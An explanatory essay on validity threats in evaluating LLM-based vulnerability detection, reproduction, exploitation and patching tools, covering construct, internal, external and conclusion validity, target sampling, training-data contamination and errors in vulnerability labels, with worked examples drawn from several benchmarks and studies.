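# Validity threats in evaluations of LLM-based security testing tools

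## What these evaluations do and what validity means

Security testing tools built on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look for flaws in program code, trigger them to show that they are real, and write repairs. Such a tool usually consists of a model and a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools, prompts, memory and a budget. To evaluate a tool, researchers run it on a small number of programs or code repositories, called targets, and count what it gets right. Most targets are open source. Readers then tend to generalize the result to all software. If a tool found most of the known flaws in ten C libraries, for example, they assume it will find most flaws in other programs too.

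That step can fail in several ways that psychologists and social scientists had named long before LLMs existed. They use the term "threats to validity" for specific reasons why a study's conclusion might be wrong.

### The four tasks

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do harm, for example to steal data, run their own code or crash the program. libgit2, a C library that lets other programs work with Git repositories, had one in versions before 0.25.1. One of its functions reads incoming network packets. When a packet is empty, that function reports success but returns a null pointer, an address that leads nowhere. The calling function tries to read through the pointer without checking it, and the program crashes. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, use this flaw to explain why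 detection can be hard, because the packet reader looks harmless until one sees what its caller does with the result.

The flaw has a public number, CVE-2016-10129. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability its own entry. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts flaws by type, such as "NULL pointer dereference". The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score, a CWE type and a list of affected products to the CVE entries (Høst, Lison and Moonen, 2025, *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs*). Evaluators rely on these records for much of their ground truth, the correct answers against which they score a tool.

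In a detection task, the tool receives source code and must determine whether it contains a vulnerability, and often where. Lira and colleagues started from 509 known vulnerabilities, showed four LLMs the functions that contained them, and asked for an explanation followed by a 1 or a 0. Other evaluators give the tool a whole repository to search.

Reproduction starts from a flaw that somebody has already described. The tool must produce a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script that triggers the flaw; for libgit2 that would be the empty packet. In exploitation, the attacker must also gain something from the flaw. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on ten capture-the-flag machines, practice computers on which a hidden string of text proves a successful break-in. It gave partial credit for intermediate steps, such as recovering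 a password or getting a first command prompt.

A patching tool must remove the flaw without breaking the program. Adding a few lines to check the pointer would fix libgit2. Deleting the packet reader would also stop the crash, which is one reason patches are hard to score.

The fourth task is part of fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A library function cannot run on its own, so it needs a fuzz harness, a small program that feeds it the generated inputs. LLMs can write the harness, the inputs, or both. Many memory errors do not crash a program immediately, so testers usually fuzz with a sanitizer, a set of checks the compiler adds so that the program stops and prints a report as soon as it accesses memory it should not.

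### Counting hits and misses

An invented case will help with the arithmetic. A company runs its new tool on five open-source projects that contain 15 known flaws. The tool reports 12 flaws, and 9 of these match the ground truth. Precision is the share of reports that are right, here 9 of 12, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the known flaws that the tool found, 9 of 15, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

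F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean for the company's tool is 0.67. This mean stays close to the lower of the two values it combines, so a tool that reports everything, or almost nothing, should score poorly.

This protection works only if the test includes code without flaws. Lira and colleagues kept only vulnerable functions, so no false alarm could occur, precision was 1.0 whatever a model answered, and F1 depended only on recall. Gemini 3 Flash flagged 402 of the 408 functions it saw without surrounding code, for an F1 of 0.993. A program that always prints "vulnerable" would have scored 1.0. Lira and colleagues explain this in their methods and warn against reading the result as overall detection performance, but their abstract gives the model's F1 without the warning.

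### The four types of validity

In the early twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do sums, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to subtle cues from the people around him about when to start and stop. Observers had counted the taps correctly but were wrong to infer from them that the horse could do arithmetic.

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. Shadish and colleagues stress that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. Even a randomised experiment does not guarantee a valid inference, since more participants may drop out of one group than the other, or the sample may be too small to show the effect.

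The company's conclusion illustrates the four types of validity. Its tool has one new feature, a second model that reviews every report from the first. The new tool matched 9 of the 15 flaws, while an older tool without the reviewer matched 6. The company announces that a reviewer makes LLM tools better at finding vulnerabilities in open-source software. This conclusion rests on several inferences, and each can be wrong even if the others are right.

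Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose the company's scoring script accepts any report that names the right file. A vague warning about a 4,000-line file would then count as a find, and the score would partly measure the ability to pick out suspicious files.

Internal validity means that the result was caused by what the study credits for it. If the new tool also runs on a newer model than the old one, the three extra finds may be due entirely to the model and not to the reviewer.

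External validity is the extent to which a study's results hold for targets, models, people and times outside the study. The five projects might all be small C programs that read image files, and a reviewer that helps on them could be useless on a web application written in Java.

Conclusion validity, which Shadish and colleagues call statistical conclusion validity, is whether the data support the stated difference or rate. Suppose the two tools found four flaws in common, the new tool found five that the old one missed, and the old one found two that the new one missed. Seven fair coin tosses will split at least as unevenly as five to two about 45 percent of the time, so the company cannot tell from these results whether the new tool is better or the difference is due to chance.

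Reducing one threat to validity can make another worse. Shadish and colleagues note that a more varied group of participants helps external validity but hurts statistical conclusion validity. The same is true of targets. If the company adds Java and Rust projects, its result will apply to a wider range of projects, but the scores will probably vary more and it will need more projects to detect a difference.

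### Where the types come from

Construct validity began in psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked on what evidence a test needs before publication, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained the new idea that resulted. Some tests can be checked against an outside criterion, as when an employer compares scores on a block-moving test with later job performance. For others, the tester can define the full range of possible items and sample from it. Construct validation is used when neither approach is adequate.

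Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, but barely with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

Skill at finding vulnerabilities is a construct. *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023), which deals with software engineering research, defines a construct as a concept that researchers can't measure directly and must represent with indicators. CVE records are an imperfect criterion for this skill because they list only the flaws that somebody found and disclosed. When a tool's report matches no CVE entry, the tool may be wrong, or the catalogue may be incomplete. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem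 with the criterion for Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first valued the scale because it tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgments, and later trusted it over the teachers.

The other types grew out of experiments in the social sciences. Donald Campbell introduced internal and external validity in 1957. He later suggested that he did so partly to correct students who believed random assignment dealt with every threat. Thomas Cook and Campbell extended the scheme to four types in 1979. In their 2002 book with William Shadish, they revised the types again so that construct and external validity each covered the people, settings, treatments and measurements in a study. Claes Wohlin and colleagues brought the four types into software engineering with their textbook *Experimentation in Software Engineering* (2000), which Lira and colleagues cite at the start of their section on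 threats.

### Construct validity in LLM benchmarks

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 LLM benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. The reviewers traced each benchmark from the ability to a task, from the task to a metric, and from the metric to a claim. Of the papers, 78.2 percent defined the ability they meant to measure, 53.4 percent offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate because agreement between reviewers who read the same paper was moderate (0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance). The sample also excludes specialised security conferences, where practice may differ.

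Bean and colleagues treat construct validity as a broad concept that includes several narrower checks. Face validity is whether the test looks, at first sight, like a test of the ability. A task built on real C code with a real CVE easily passes this check, unlike a quiz on security vocabulary. Content validity is whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge a gap here, since their capture-the-flag machines leave out stealth, movement from one computer to the next, and active defenders. The review by Bean and colleagues also lists ecological validity, which is how well the test matches real settings, and predictive validity, which is how well its results predict later performance.

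The remaining checks compare the test with other measurements. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they do not agree too closely with scores on tests of other abilities. If a vulnerability benchmark ranks models exactly as a general coding benchmark does, it may only be measuring coding skill. Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard, such as the number of reports that a project's maintainers later confirm.

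Kearns (2025) suggests in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that even if every benchmark has problems, many of them together should give a better estimate of the underlying ability, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces random error. This kind of convergent evidence may be less reliable in security, because benchmarks that draw on the same public CVE entries can share the same errors, which do not average out.

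### One threat under several headings

Cronbach and Meehl placed content and criterion validation alongside construct validation, while Bean and colleagues include them within it. Because these boundaries are loose, authors classify the same threat differently. The clearest example is training-data contamination, in which test items or their answers appear in a model's training data, so a flaw the model seems to find may be one it memorized.

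Lira and colleagues classify training-data contamination as a threat to construct validity, as does *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), an audit of the reasoning behind models' verdicts on code. Bean and colleagues also discuss it as a construct issue. It appears under internal validity in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), in the capture-the-flag study by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, and in the work of Høst and colleagues a year earlier. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of 26 Python repositories, doesn't assign it a type, but the concern that memory could inflate recall compared with unseen code sounds most like external validity.

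These different headings need not be mistakes, because contamination can undermine several inferences and the right heading depends on which one is meant. If both of the company's tools use the same model, and that model read all 15 CVE entries in training, the score partly measures memory. This weakens the construct validity of the claim that the tool can find vulnerabilities, and the external validity of the claim that it will do as well on private code. The claim that the reviewer caused the improvement might still hold, since both tools had the same unfair help.

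Training-data contamination can affect two test conditions differently even when both use the same functions. Lira and colleagues tested whether extra context helps by adding the code of the functions that the target function calls. On the same 237 functions, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 73.8 to 54.0 percent. They suggest that the added code is noise that degrades the model's performance. But if the model recognised some of these functions from training, and the added code made them harder to recognise, that alone could cause a similar drop. Contamination would then be a threat to internal validity, although the paper lists it under construct validity. Repeating the comparison on flaws disclosed after the model's training ended would help to separate the two explanations.

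When assessing a threat, it is more useful to identify which sentence of the conclusion would be false if the threat were real than to decide which category the threat belongs to. Shadish and colleagues similarly caution that a typology does not replace analysis of the particular case.

Other threats also appear under varying headings. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* reports under internal validity that each LLM configuration was run once because of cost. A single run mostly leaves open whether the differences would show up again in a second one, which is a question of conclusion validity. Lira and colleagues put the absence of non-vulnerable functions under external validity, although it limits what their F1 means even for the functions they did test. Someone who read only that paper's construct validity paragraph would learn about contamination and the single person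 who graded the explanations, but not that false alarms could never lower the score.

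## Choosing the targets

The company in the last section tested its tool on five open-source projects. How well its result generalizes to other projects depends a good deal on how it chose those five. If an engineer took whatever was already on her laptop, nobody can tell which other projects the five resemble.

A more careful evaluator defines which programs the claim covers, finds a list of them, sets rules for which to keep, selects targets at random or by judgment, and records which programs dropped out at each step.

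### Population, frame and rules

The population is the full set of things a claim covers. Nobody could list every program in "software in general". "Maintained open-source programs in C, Java or Python that read untrusted input" is a narrower population, and the company could at least check whether a given program belongs to it.

The sampling frame is the list from which the evaluator takes the targets. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, point out that no complete list of software exists, even for one country or one programming language. Researchers use partial lists instead, such as the public projects on GitHub, and even a perfect sample then represents only the list. In their example, two researchers want to study all software projects in Brazil but have a list of public-sector projects only. Drawing more projects from that list will not tell them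 about the private sector.

Security evaluations often use a list of flaws as their sampling frame, so they include only programs in which those flaws were found. *VulnGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that search whole repositories, uses 184 GitHub-reviewed security advisories from 23 repositories. Its selection method excludes programs with no advisory, whether they are safe or nobody has looked for flaws in them.

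Evaluators then narrow the sampling frame with inclusion rules, which may require a certain language, recent activity, a working build, or a recorded flaw with a known fix. Each rule also narrows the population to which the result can apply. Baltes and Ralph ask whether a random sample is still meaningful if the researcher has already excluded 99 percent of the population.

The rules for choosing targets should be clear enough for another team to apply. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that the researchers selected the Python repositories together. A joint choice protects against one person's whims, but it doesn't give another team a rule to follow.

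### Drawing or picking

In simple random sampling, every item in the frame has the same chance of selection, which in practice requires a random number generator. In stratified random sampling, the evaluator divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. Purposive sampling means choosing items by some logic, for example the programs that attackers target most. Convenience sampling means using whatever items are easily available.

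A random sample can match its frame poorly, especially when the sample is small. Baltes and Ralph describe a frame in which 70 percent of the projects are open source. One researcher draws ten projects at random and gets only four that are open source. A result of four or fewer would happen by chance about one time in twenty. Her colleague picks 14 open-source and 6 closed-source projects by hand, which exactly matches the frame's proportion of open-source projects.

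Baltes and Ralph also examined 120 papers from four leading software engineering outlets. Of the 204 sampling steps in these papers, 149 were purposive and 23 used convenience sampling. Only 17 involved a random draw, and in 11 of those the researchers drew from a set that was not random. In 49 cases, the paper did not explain where the sample came from. The most common defence of a sample, given in 29 papers, was that its contents were "real". Real programs are usually better targets than toy ones, but they are not necessarily typical.

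Baltes and Ralph don't treat hand-picking a sample as a fault in itself. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, built 265 tasks from nine critical systems, including the Firefox browser and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. This choice makes sense for testing how well agents review code that much of the internet depends on. Recall on these tasks ranged from 32.5 to 78.1 percent across eight recent models, but those figures would be a poor estimate of recall on an ordinary repository.

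Targets can also drop out after sampling, often for reasons related to their difficulty. A program may have files too large for the model or need an obsolete compiler. Evaluators should therefore report how many candidates each selection rule removed and why each sampled target that dropped out did so.

Khalal, Fettal and colleagues (2026) report in *When Labels Are Scarce* how they selected research papers on vulnerability detection. They started with 9,983 records, kept 1,994 after removing duplicates and filtering by keyword, read 121 in full and retained 69. They added another 47 by following citations. These add up to 116 papers, but the final set has 110, a discrepancy readers can notice only because the counts were published.

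### What the usual sources leave out

OSS-Fuzz is a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Evaluators like its records because each one includes an input that triggers the flaw. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), the 105 tasks in SecureAgentBench, a test of whether agents write secure code, come from OSS-Fuzz flaws. But a flaw enters these records only if the program builds with a fuzzer, somebody has written a harness that reaches the code, and the flaw causes a crash or a sanitizer report. A flaw that lets one customer of a web application read another's invoices usually causes no error, so it is unlikely to be recorded.

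This also pushes evaluations towards C and C++, where memory errors are common because the languages leave many checks to the programmer. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark for security fixes, consists only of C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing, as Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *BountyBench*. A tool can do well on that benchmark and still be weak on web code. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the detection rate varied with the source code as well as the model and the prompt. Every model missed a stored cross-site scripting flaw in the responsive-lightbox plugin. Such a flaw lets an attacker save a script on a website so that it runs in other visitors' browsers.

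The problem with popular GitHub repositories is that models have probably trained on their code, which many people have read, used and written about. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined two benchmarks for ordinary bug fixing and detected their repositories in the training data of every closed model it analysed. *Breaking the Silence* (2023) cites an experiment in which LLMs did much worse on projects from SourceForge, an older hosting site, than on projects from GitHub. Those models are long out of date, and unfamiliar coding styles could explain the gap just as well as memorisation. Still, the advice to take targets from more than one site seems sound.

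If a test needs to run the program, evaluators are more likely to choose programs they can build. These tend to have active maintainers, standard build tools and no dependence on special hardware. Evaluators are likely to leave out code for industrial controllers, or an old banking system that runs only on its owner's servers.

Closed software is hard to include. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (2025) used compiled versions of popular open-source projects as a substitute, because security patches for closed programs are difficult to obtain. Compiling the projects gives the models the same kind of file that a closed vendor would ship, but it doesn't change who wrote the code or what the program is for.

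### Flaws on record and flaws that exist

Flaw records are incomplete. Khalal and colleagues observe that labelled examples of vulnerabilities are also unevenly spread across projects, languages and flaw types, and that they are expensive to gather.

Suppose a program contains 40 memory errors and 40 missing permission checks. Years of fuzzing have uncovered 30 of the memory errors, but users have reported only 5 of the missing checks. A new tool can find 80 percent of the memory errors and 20 percent of the missing checks. It finds 25 of the 35 recorded flaws (24 memory errors and 1 missing check), a recall of 71 percent. It would find 40 of all 80 flaws (32 memory errors and 8 missing checks), a recall of 50 percent. Even 50 percent is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that the unrecorded memory errors are no harder to find than the recorded ones.

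Earlier testing raises a tool's score on old OSS-Fuzz flaws, because these are all flaws that an automatic method could find. It lowers the score when the tool searches the current versions of the same programs, because most of the easy flaws are gone. A tool that finds almost nothing there may still be very useful on untested code.

Precision also falls on hardened programs, even when the tool raises the same number of false alarms. A tool that raises ten false alarms per program and finds ten real flaws in untested code has a precision of 50 percent. If it finds only one real flaw in a hardened program, its precision there is 9 percent.

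### BountyBench's 25 systems

A bug-bounty programme pays outsiders who report valid flaws, so a payment shows that the organisation accepted the flaw as real and worth paying for. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from such reports. They state that each system had to be an open-source GitHub repository with public bounty reports. They focused on recent disclosures, and 85 percent date from 2024 or 2025.

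The researchers then had to install each system, reproduce each flaw, write an attack that worked automatically, and check a patch. Adding a system or task took up to tens of hours.

The resulting 25 systems and 40 flaws vary in some respects. The programs range from 2,536 to 793,398 lines of code. The flaws fall into nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of risks to web applications.

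The programs are less varied in purpose. Fifteen of them, including LangChain and MLflow, are tools for building or running AI and machine-learning software, and these account for 30 of the 40 flaws. MLflow and the chat program LibreChat together account for nine. Only curl, a data-transfer program, is written mainly in C, and it accounts for one flaw.

No stated rule required the targets to be AI tools. They are probably in the sample because many of the reports it was drawn from are from huntr, a bug bounty platform that concentrates on AI and machine-learning software. A success rate averaged over the 40 flaws therefore depends mostly on one kind of program.

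Bounty programmes also over-represent organisations that can pay, and hunters presumably go where the rewards are good. Zhang and colleagues describe how they selected tasks but don't say how many repositories they considered or abandoned. Because each system required so much manual work, it would help to know whether they dropped the ones that were hardest to install.

### Picking six targets from a frame

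In *Diversity in Software Engineering Research*, Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird (2013) distinguish representative samples from diverse ones. A representative sample contains each subgroup in proportion to its size in the population, while a diverse sample contains every subgroup in roughly equal numbers. If a population has 400 projects of type X and 100 of type Y, a sample of four X and one Y would be representative, and a sample of one each would be diverse.

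They also propose a measure called coverage, the share of the population that resembles at least one target. The evaluator first chooses the dimensions that matter, such as language and number of lines. Two projects count as similar only if they are similar in every dimension. For categories such as language, the values must be identical. For numbers, the default rule is

|log₁₀(a) − log₁₀(b)| ≤ 0.5

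so the larger value can be at most about 3.2 times the smaller. For a set of targets P and a population U,

coverage = (number of projects in U similar to at least one project in P) ÷ (number of projects in U)

Nagappan and colleagues measured how well the projects studied in two years of papers from two leading conferences represented a population of 20,028 active open-source projects. The 207 studied projects they could match to that population covered over 90 percent of it on each of seven dimensions separately, but only 9.15 percent when a project had to be similar to a studied one on all seven.

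The blog Shape of Code argues that this method is quota or coverage sampling, and that calling it representative is misleading. The objection to the word is fair, because Nagappan and colleagues define the two ideas separately but then use "representativeness" in the heading of a table of coverage scores.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the company has a sampling frame of 600 repositories that passed its rules and can test six of them. It counts a project as small if it has fewer than 50,000 lines of code.

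| Language and size | File parsing | Network services | Web applications | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C/C++, small | 90 | 80 | 40 | 210 |
| C/C++, large | 45 | 40 | 5 | 90 |
| Java, small | 15 | 20 | 25 | 60 |
| Java, large | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Python, small | 30 | 30 | 80 | 140 |
| Python, large | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |

A fifth of the frame is Java, but a simple random sample of six would contain no Java project about 26 percent of the time. The company could instead treat each row as a stratum and draw one project from each. This guarantees a small and a large project in each language, though all six targets might still be file parsers.

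So the company assigns a domain to each row before drawing projects. It assigns file parsing to small C/C++ and large Java, network services to large C/C++ and small Python, and web applications to small Java and large Python. Each domain appears once in a small program and once in a large one, in two different languages. Within each chosen cell, the company orders the projects with a random number generator and takes the first. If that project won't build, the company records the failure and moves on to the next.

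If projects count as similar only when they share a cell, these six targets cover 215 of the 600 projects, or 36 percent. Choosing one target from each of the six fullest cells would maximize coverage at 375 projects, or 62.5 percent, but five of those cells are C/C++ and none is Java. That selection might suit a claim about the most common kinds of project in the frame, but the balanced set is better for a claim that the tool works in all three languages.

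When the company averages results from the balanced set, the weighting of each language affects the figure. Suppose the tool finds 80 percent of the flaws in the C/C++ targets, 30 percent in the Java targets and 50 percent in the Python targets. The plain average is 53 percent, but weighting each language by its share of the frame gives 61 percent. With only one target per cell, the company also can't see how much projects in the same cell differ, so the margin of error around either figure will be wide.

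### Open-source flaws against one closed system

All the frames so far consist of open-source programs. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues (2025) compared results on open-source programs with those on a closed-source one. They suspected that training-data contamination inflates the open-source scores.

The open-source set was CWE-Bench-Java, which has 120 Java projects with one recorded vulnerability each. The researchers dropped 20 projects for technical reasons, such as files too large for a model to read or an incomplete project history, which left 100 flaws. The closed-source set had 35 flaws, all from Teamscale, a commercial tool that checks software quality and has over 1.7 million lines of Java and TypeScript. Two of the paper's five authors work for the company that makes Teamscale.

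For each flaw, Dozono and colleagues gave a model the files that developers later changed to fix the flaw and asked for the vulnerable methods (Java functions). A reported vulnerability counted as correct if it included at least one method that the fix had changed, and as a false positive otherwise.

| Model | Precision, open | Precision, closed | Recall, open | Recall, closed | F1, open | F1, closed |
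|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Every model did worse on Teamscale by every measure. Average precision fell from 56 to 34 percent, and F1 fell by about 20 points. The drop in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

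The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. Unlike the open-source projects, Teamscale is absent from training data, but it also has its own domain, its own coding style and a single team of developers, any of which could make its flaws harder to find. Testing more Teamscale flaws would make its score more precise but would not separate these causes. Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that the system could be an outlier and call their work a case study, but in their discussion they describe the results as "strong evidence" that contamination inflates performance, a stronger claim than the design supports.

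The mix of flaws differed as well. Dozono and colleagues sorted the flaws into two broad classes, access control and injection. Access control made up 71 percent of the Teamscale flaws and 46 percent of the open-source ones. This difference can't explain the gap, because the models found access-control flaws more often than injection flaws in the open-source set. If that set had Teamscale's proportions, its average recall would rise from 0.67 to about 0.70, and the gap would be slightly wider.

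A bigger difficulty is that the same class may contain different kinds of flaws in each set. All 46 access-control flaws in the open-source set are path traversals, in which an attacker uses ".." in a file name to escape from a permitted folder. The Teamscale flaws had no CWE numbers, so the access-control class there may include other mistakes, such as a missing permission check. From the open-source set to the Teamscale set, average F1 fell by 27 points for access control and by about 16 for injection. Contamination might affect the two classes differently, or the Teamscale access-control flaws might be a harder kind.

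Dozono and colleagues also compared older and newer flaws within the open-source code alone. Of these flaws, 81 had CVE records from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 or later. F1 was lower on the newer flaws for all five models, by 5 to 26 points, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini had any statistically significant drop. They call the result inconclusive. They suggest that vulnerable code may have been in the training data long before anyone reported the flaw, and that newer code may resemble training data because AI assistants helped write it.

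Eighteen of the 19 newer flaws have CVE records from 2023, while the models' training cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024. All 18 records predate the cutoffs of the two Claude models, and many probably predate those of the other three. Many of the supposedly unseen flaws could therefore have been in the training data, so a small difference between the results for older and newer flaws is weak evidence against contamination.

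A better test would use several closed systems and several open ones, matched for language, domain and type of flaw, plus open-source flaws disclosed well after every model's cutoff. If contamination explains the gap, models should do about as badly on the late open-source flaws as on the closed ones. If the closed code is harder, they should do about as well on the late flaws as on the early ones. The explanation could also vary by language, since Dozono and colleagues cite an earlier study of code completion and summarisation that found no significant difference between open and closed code in C# but a decline on closed code in C++.

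All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer work on closed code does not repeat the comparison, although some of it reports much higher scores. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports that MDASH, a system of more than 100 AI agents, found 96 percent of the flaws confirmed over five years in one Windows component and all of those in another. According to SecurityBrief Asia, there were 28 such flaws in the first component and 7 in the second. MDASH also found all 21 flaws Microsoft had planted in a private driver, with no false positives. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* explains that Microsoft had never released this driver, so the models are unlikely to have seen its code in training.

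MDASH is a far more elaborate tool than a single prompt to GPT-4o, so its scores can't show how much of the gap on Teamscale came from contamination. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Although the Windows source code is closed, the Windows flaws may also have appeared in training data, because Microsoft publishes security advisories and outside researchers often analyse its patches. MDASH also scored 88.45 percent on CyberGym, a public benchmark whose main task is to reproduce flaws from a description, so the score isn't a comparable open-source result.

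*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) instead tests an agent on an organisation's own confirmed vulnerabilities. It argues that public benchmarks cover generic flaws and miss those that dominate a particular codebase, such as permission gaps in an in-house framework or misuse of an internal library. Sampling is much easier for an organisation that only wants to know whether a tool works on its own code, because it can list every flaw it has confirmed. It still has to account for the flaws that nobody there has found.

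## Scoring detection when the flaws are already known

Once the company has chosen its targets, it needs a list of their known flaws and a rule for matching the tool's reports to that list. The scoring script will produce a score even if the list is wrong, the test contains too little harmless code, or somebody has already directed the tool to the flawed code, and the score alone won't reveal any of these problems.

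### How fixes become labels

Researchers build most datasets of known flaws from commits that fix vulnerabilities. A commit records the lines a developer removed and added in one change to a program. Researchers find these commits by following links from CVE entries or by searching commit messages for security words. A script then takes every function these commits changed and labels its old version vulnerable. Functions with no known flaw count as secure.

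In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) checked by hand 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three popular datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reading the commits. Only 151 of the 300 functions contained the flaw: 65 in DiverseVul, 47 in Devign and 39 in BigVul.

Of the 146 labels they judged wrong, 71 belonged to functions that developers had changed only because of the repair. If the fix for a buffer overflow adds a parameter for the buffer's size, every function that calls the repaired one must change too, and the script labels them all vulnerable. Another 34 came from unrelated edits in the same commit, such as a new comment. The remaining 41 came from mistakes in identifying the fixing commits, and 27 of those were in Devign, whose builders relied only on keywords in commit messages.

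With labels like these, a perfect detector would flag only 39 of the 100 BigVul functions and score 39 percent recall. A less accurate tool that also flagged the non-vulnerable callers would score higher.

Manual checking also produces errors. The two researchers agreed on 82 percent of the functions before they discussed the rest. An earlier check by Roland Croft and colleagues found about 80 percent of Devign's labels accurate, while Risse and colleagues found 47 percent. Risse and colleagues suggest that the figures differ because Croft's team included functions labelled secure, where the labels are more often right, and accepted a function as vulnerable even if it only called a vulnerable one.

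Croft's team also found many duplicate functions, some with contradictory labels. A function that appears ten times counts ten times in the score, although it is only one piece of evidence. If two copies have opposite labels, a tool that answers consistently must get one of them wrong.

### Answer keys from a scanner and from audits

*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* takes its answer key from Bandit, a scanner that checks Python code against fixed rules, rather than from commits. The researchers ran Bandit on three repositories, kept its 41 warnings of medium or high severity, and measured how many an LLM agent reproduced with each of three open models hosted on a laptop.

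Bandit's rules flag patterns such as running a command through a shell, which can be harmless in context. Recall in this study therefore measures agreement with Bandit. An agent gets credit for repeating Bandit's false alarms but none for finding real flaws outside its rules. The models reported a few plausible flaws that Bandit missed, including an insecure path traversal in the habit tracker Beaverhabits. The paper calls these unverifiable because Bandit did not register them, although a person could have tried the attack.

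The warning counts are also very small. Beaverhabits had four of the 41 warnings, so the recall of 0.25 that every model achieved there represents one match or two half-credits. Yum, a package manager, had none, so its recall is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The paper reports it as 0.00 and then subtracts the false-positive rate to get a composite score, which makes Yum the lowest-scoring repository for all three models. The models probably were poor at the task, since they often invented file names and line numbers, but these recall figures are weak evidence of that.

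Even answers taken from professional audits may be wrong. EVMbench, which OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, contains 120 flaws from 40 audits of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such contracts, reviewed some of the entries and called four of the high-severity ones invalid because the attacks they describe don't work.

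One of these entries describes a subtraction that drops below zero and wraps round to a huge number, letting an attacker drain deposits. But the contract requires a version of Solidity that cancels the transaction when a subtraction drops below zero. Another entry describes a customer cancelling the same order twice and collecting two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the second cancellation fails because the first erases the order's owner and the contract checks that an owner exists.

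OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in this dispute. It sells audits, recommends that experienced auditors review benchmarks, and ends its post by advertising its own AI security work. However, its objections are specific enough for others to check against the code.

OpenZeppelin also argues that four wrong entries are enough to reorder a leaderboard. If every entry counts equally, removing four of 120 changes a tool's recall by at most about 3.3 percentage points. That could reverse the order of two tools with close scores but would not explain a wide gap. The share of bad entries in the whole benchmark is unknown, because OpenZeppelin doesn't say how many it reviewed. It looked only at audits from after August 2025, to reduce the chance of memorised answers. All four disputed entries concern contracts for one blockchain, Tempo.

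### A function without its callers

Even a correct label can be impossible to infer from the code given to the model. One flaw in DiverseVul, CVE-2021-29599, is in a function that splits a block of data into equal parts. The function divides by the number of parts, so the program crashes if a caller passes zero. There is no vulnerability if every caller checks for zero first, but the function's own code is the same in both cases.

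Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning, published from 2020 to 2024 in leading outlets. In 88 percent of them, the task was to decide from a single function whether it contained a flaw. The two researchers therefore went back to the 151 functions with real flaws and found none whose flaw could be identified from the function alone. In about half the cases, whether the function was flawed depended on another function that it called, and in most of the rest on the arguments that callers passed in.

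They then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82.

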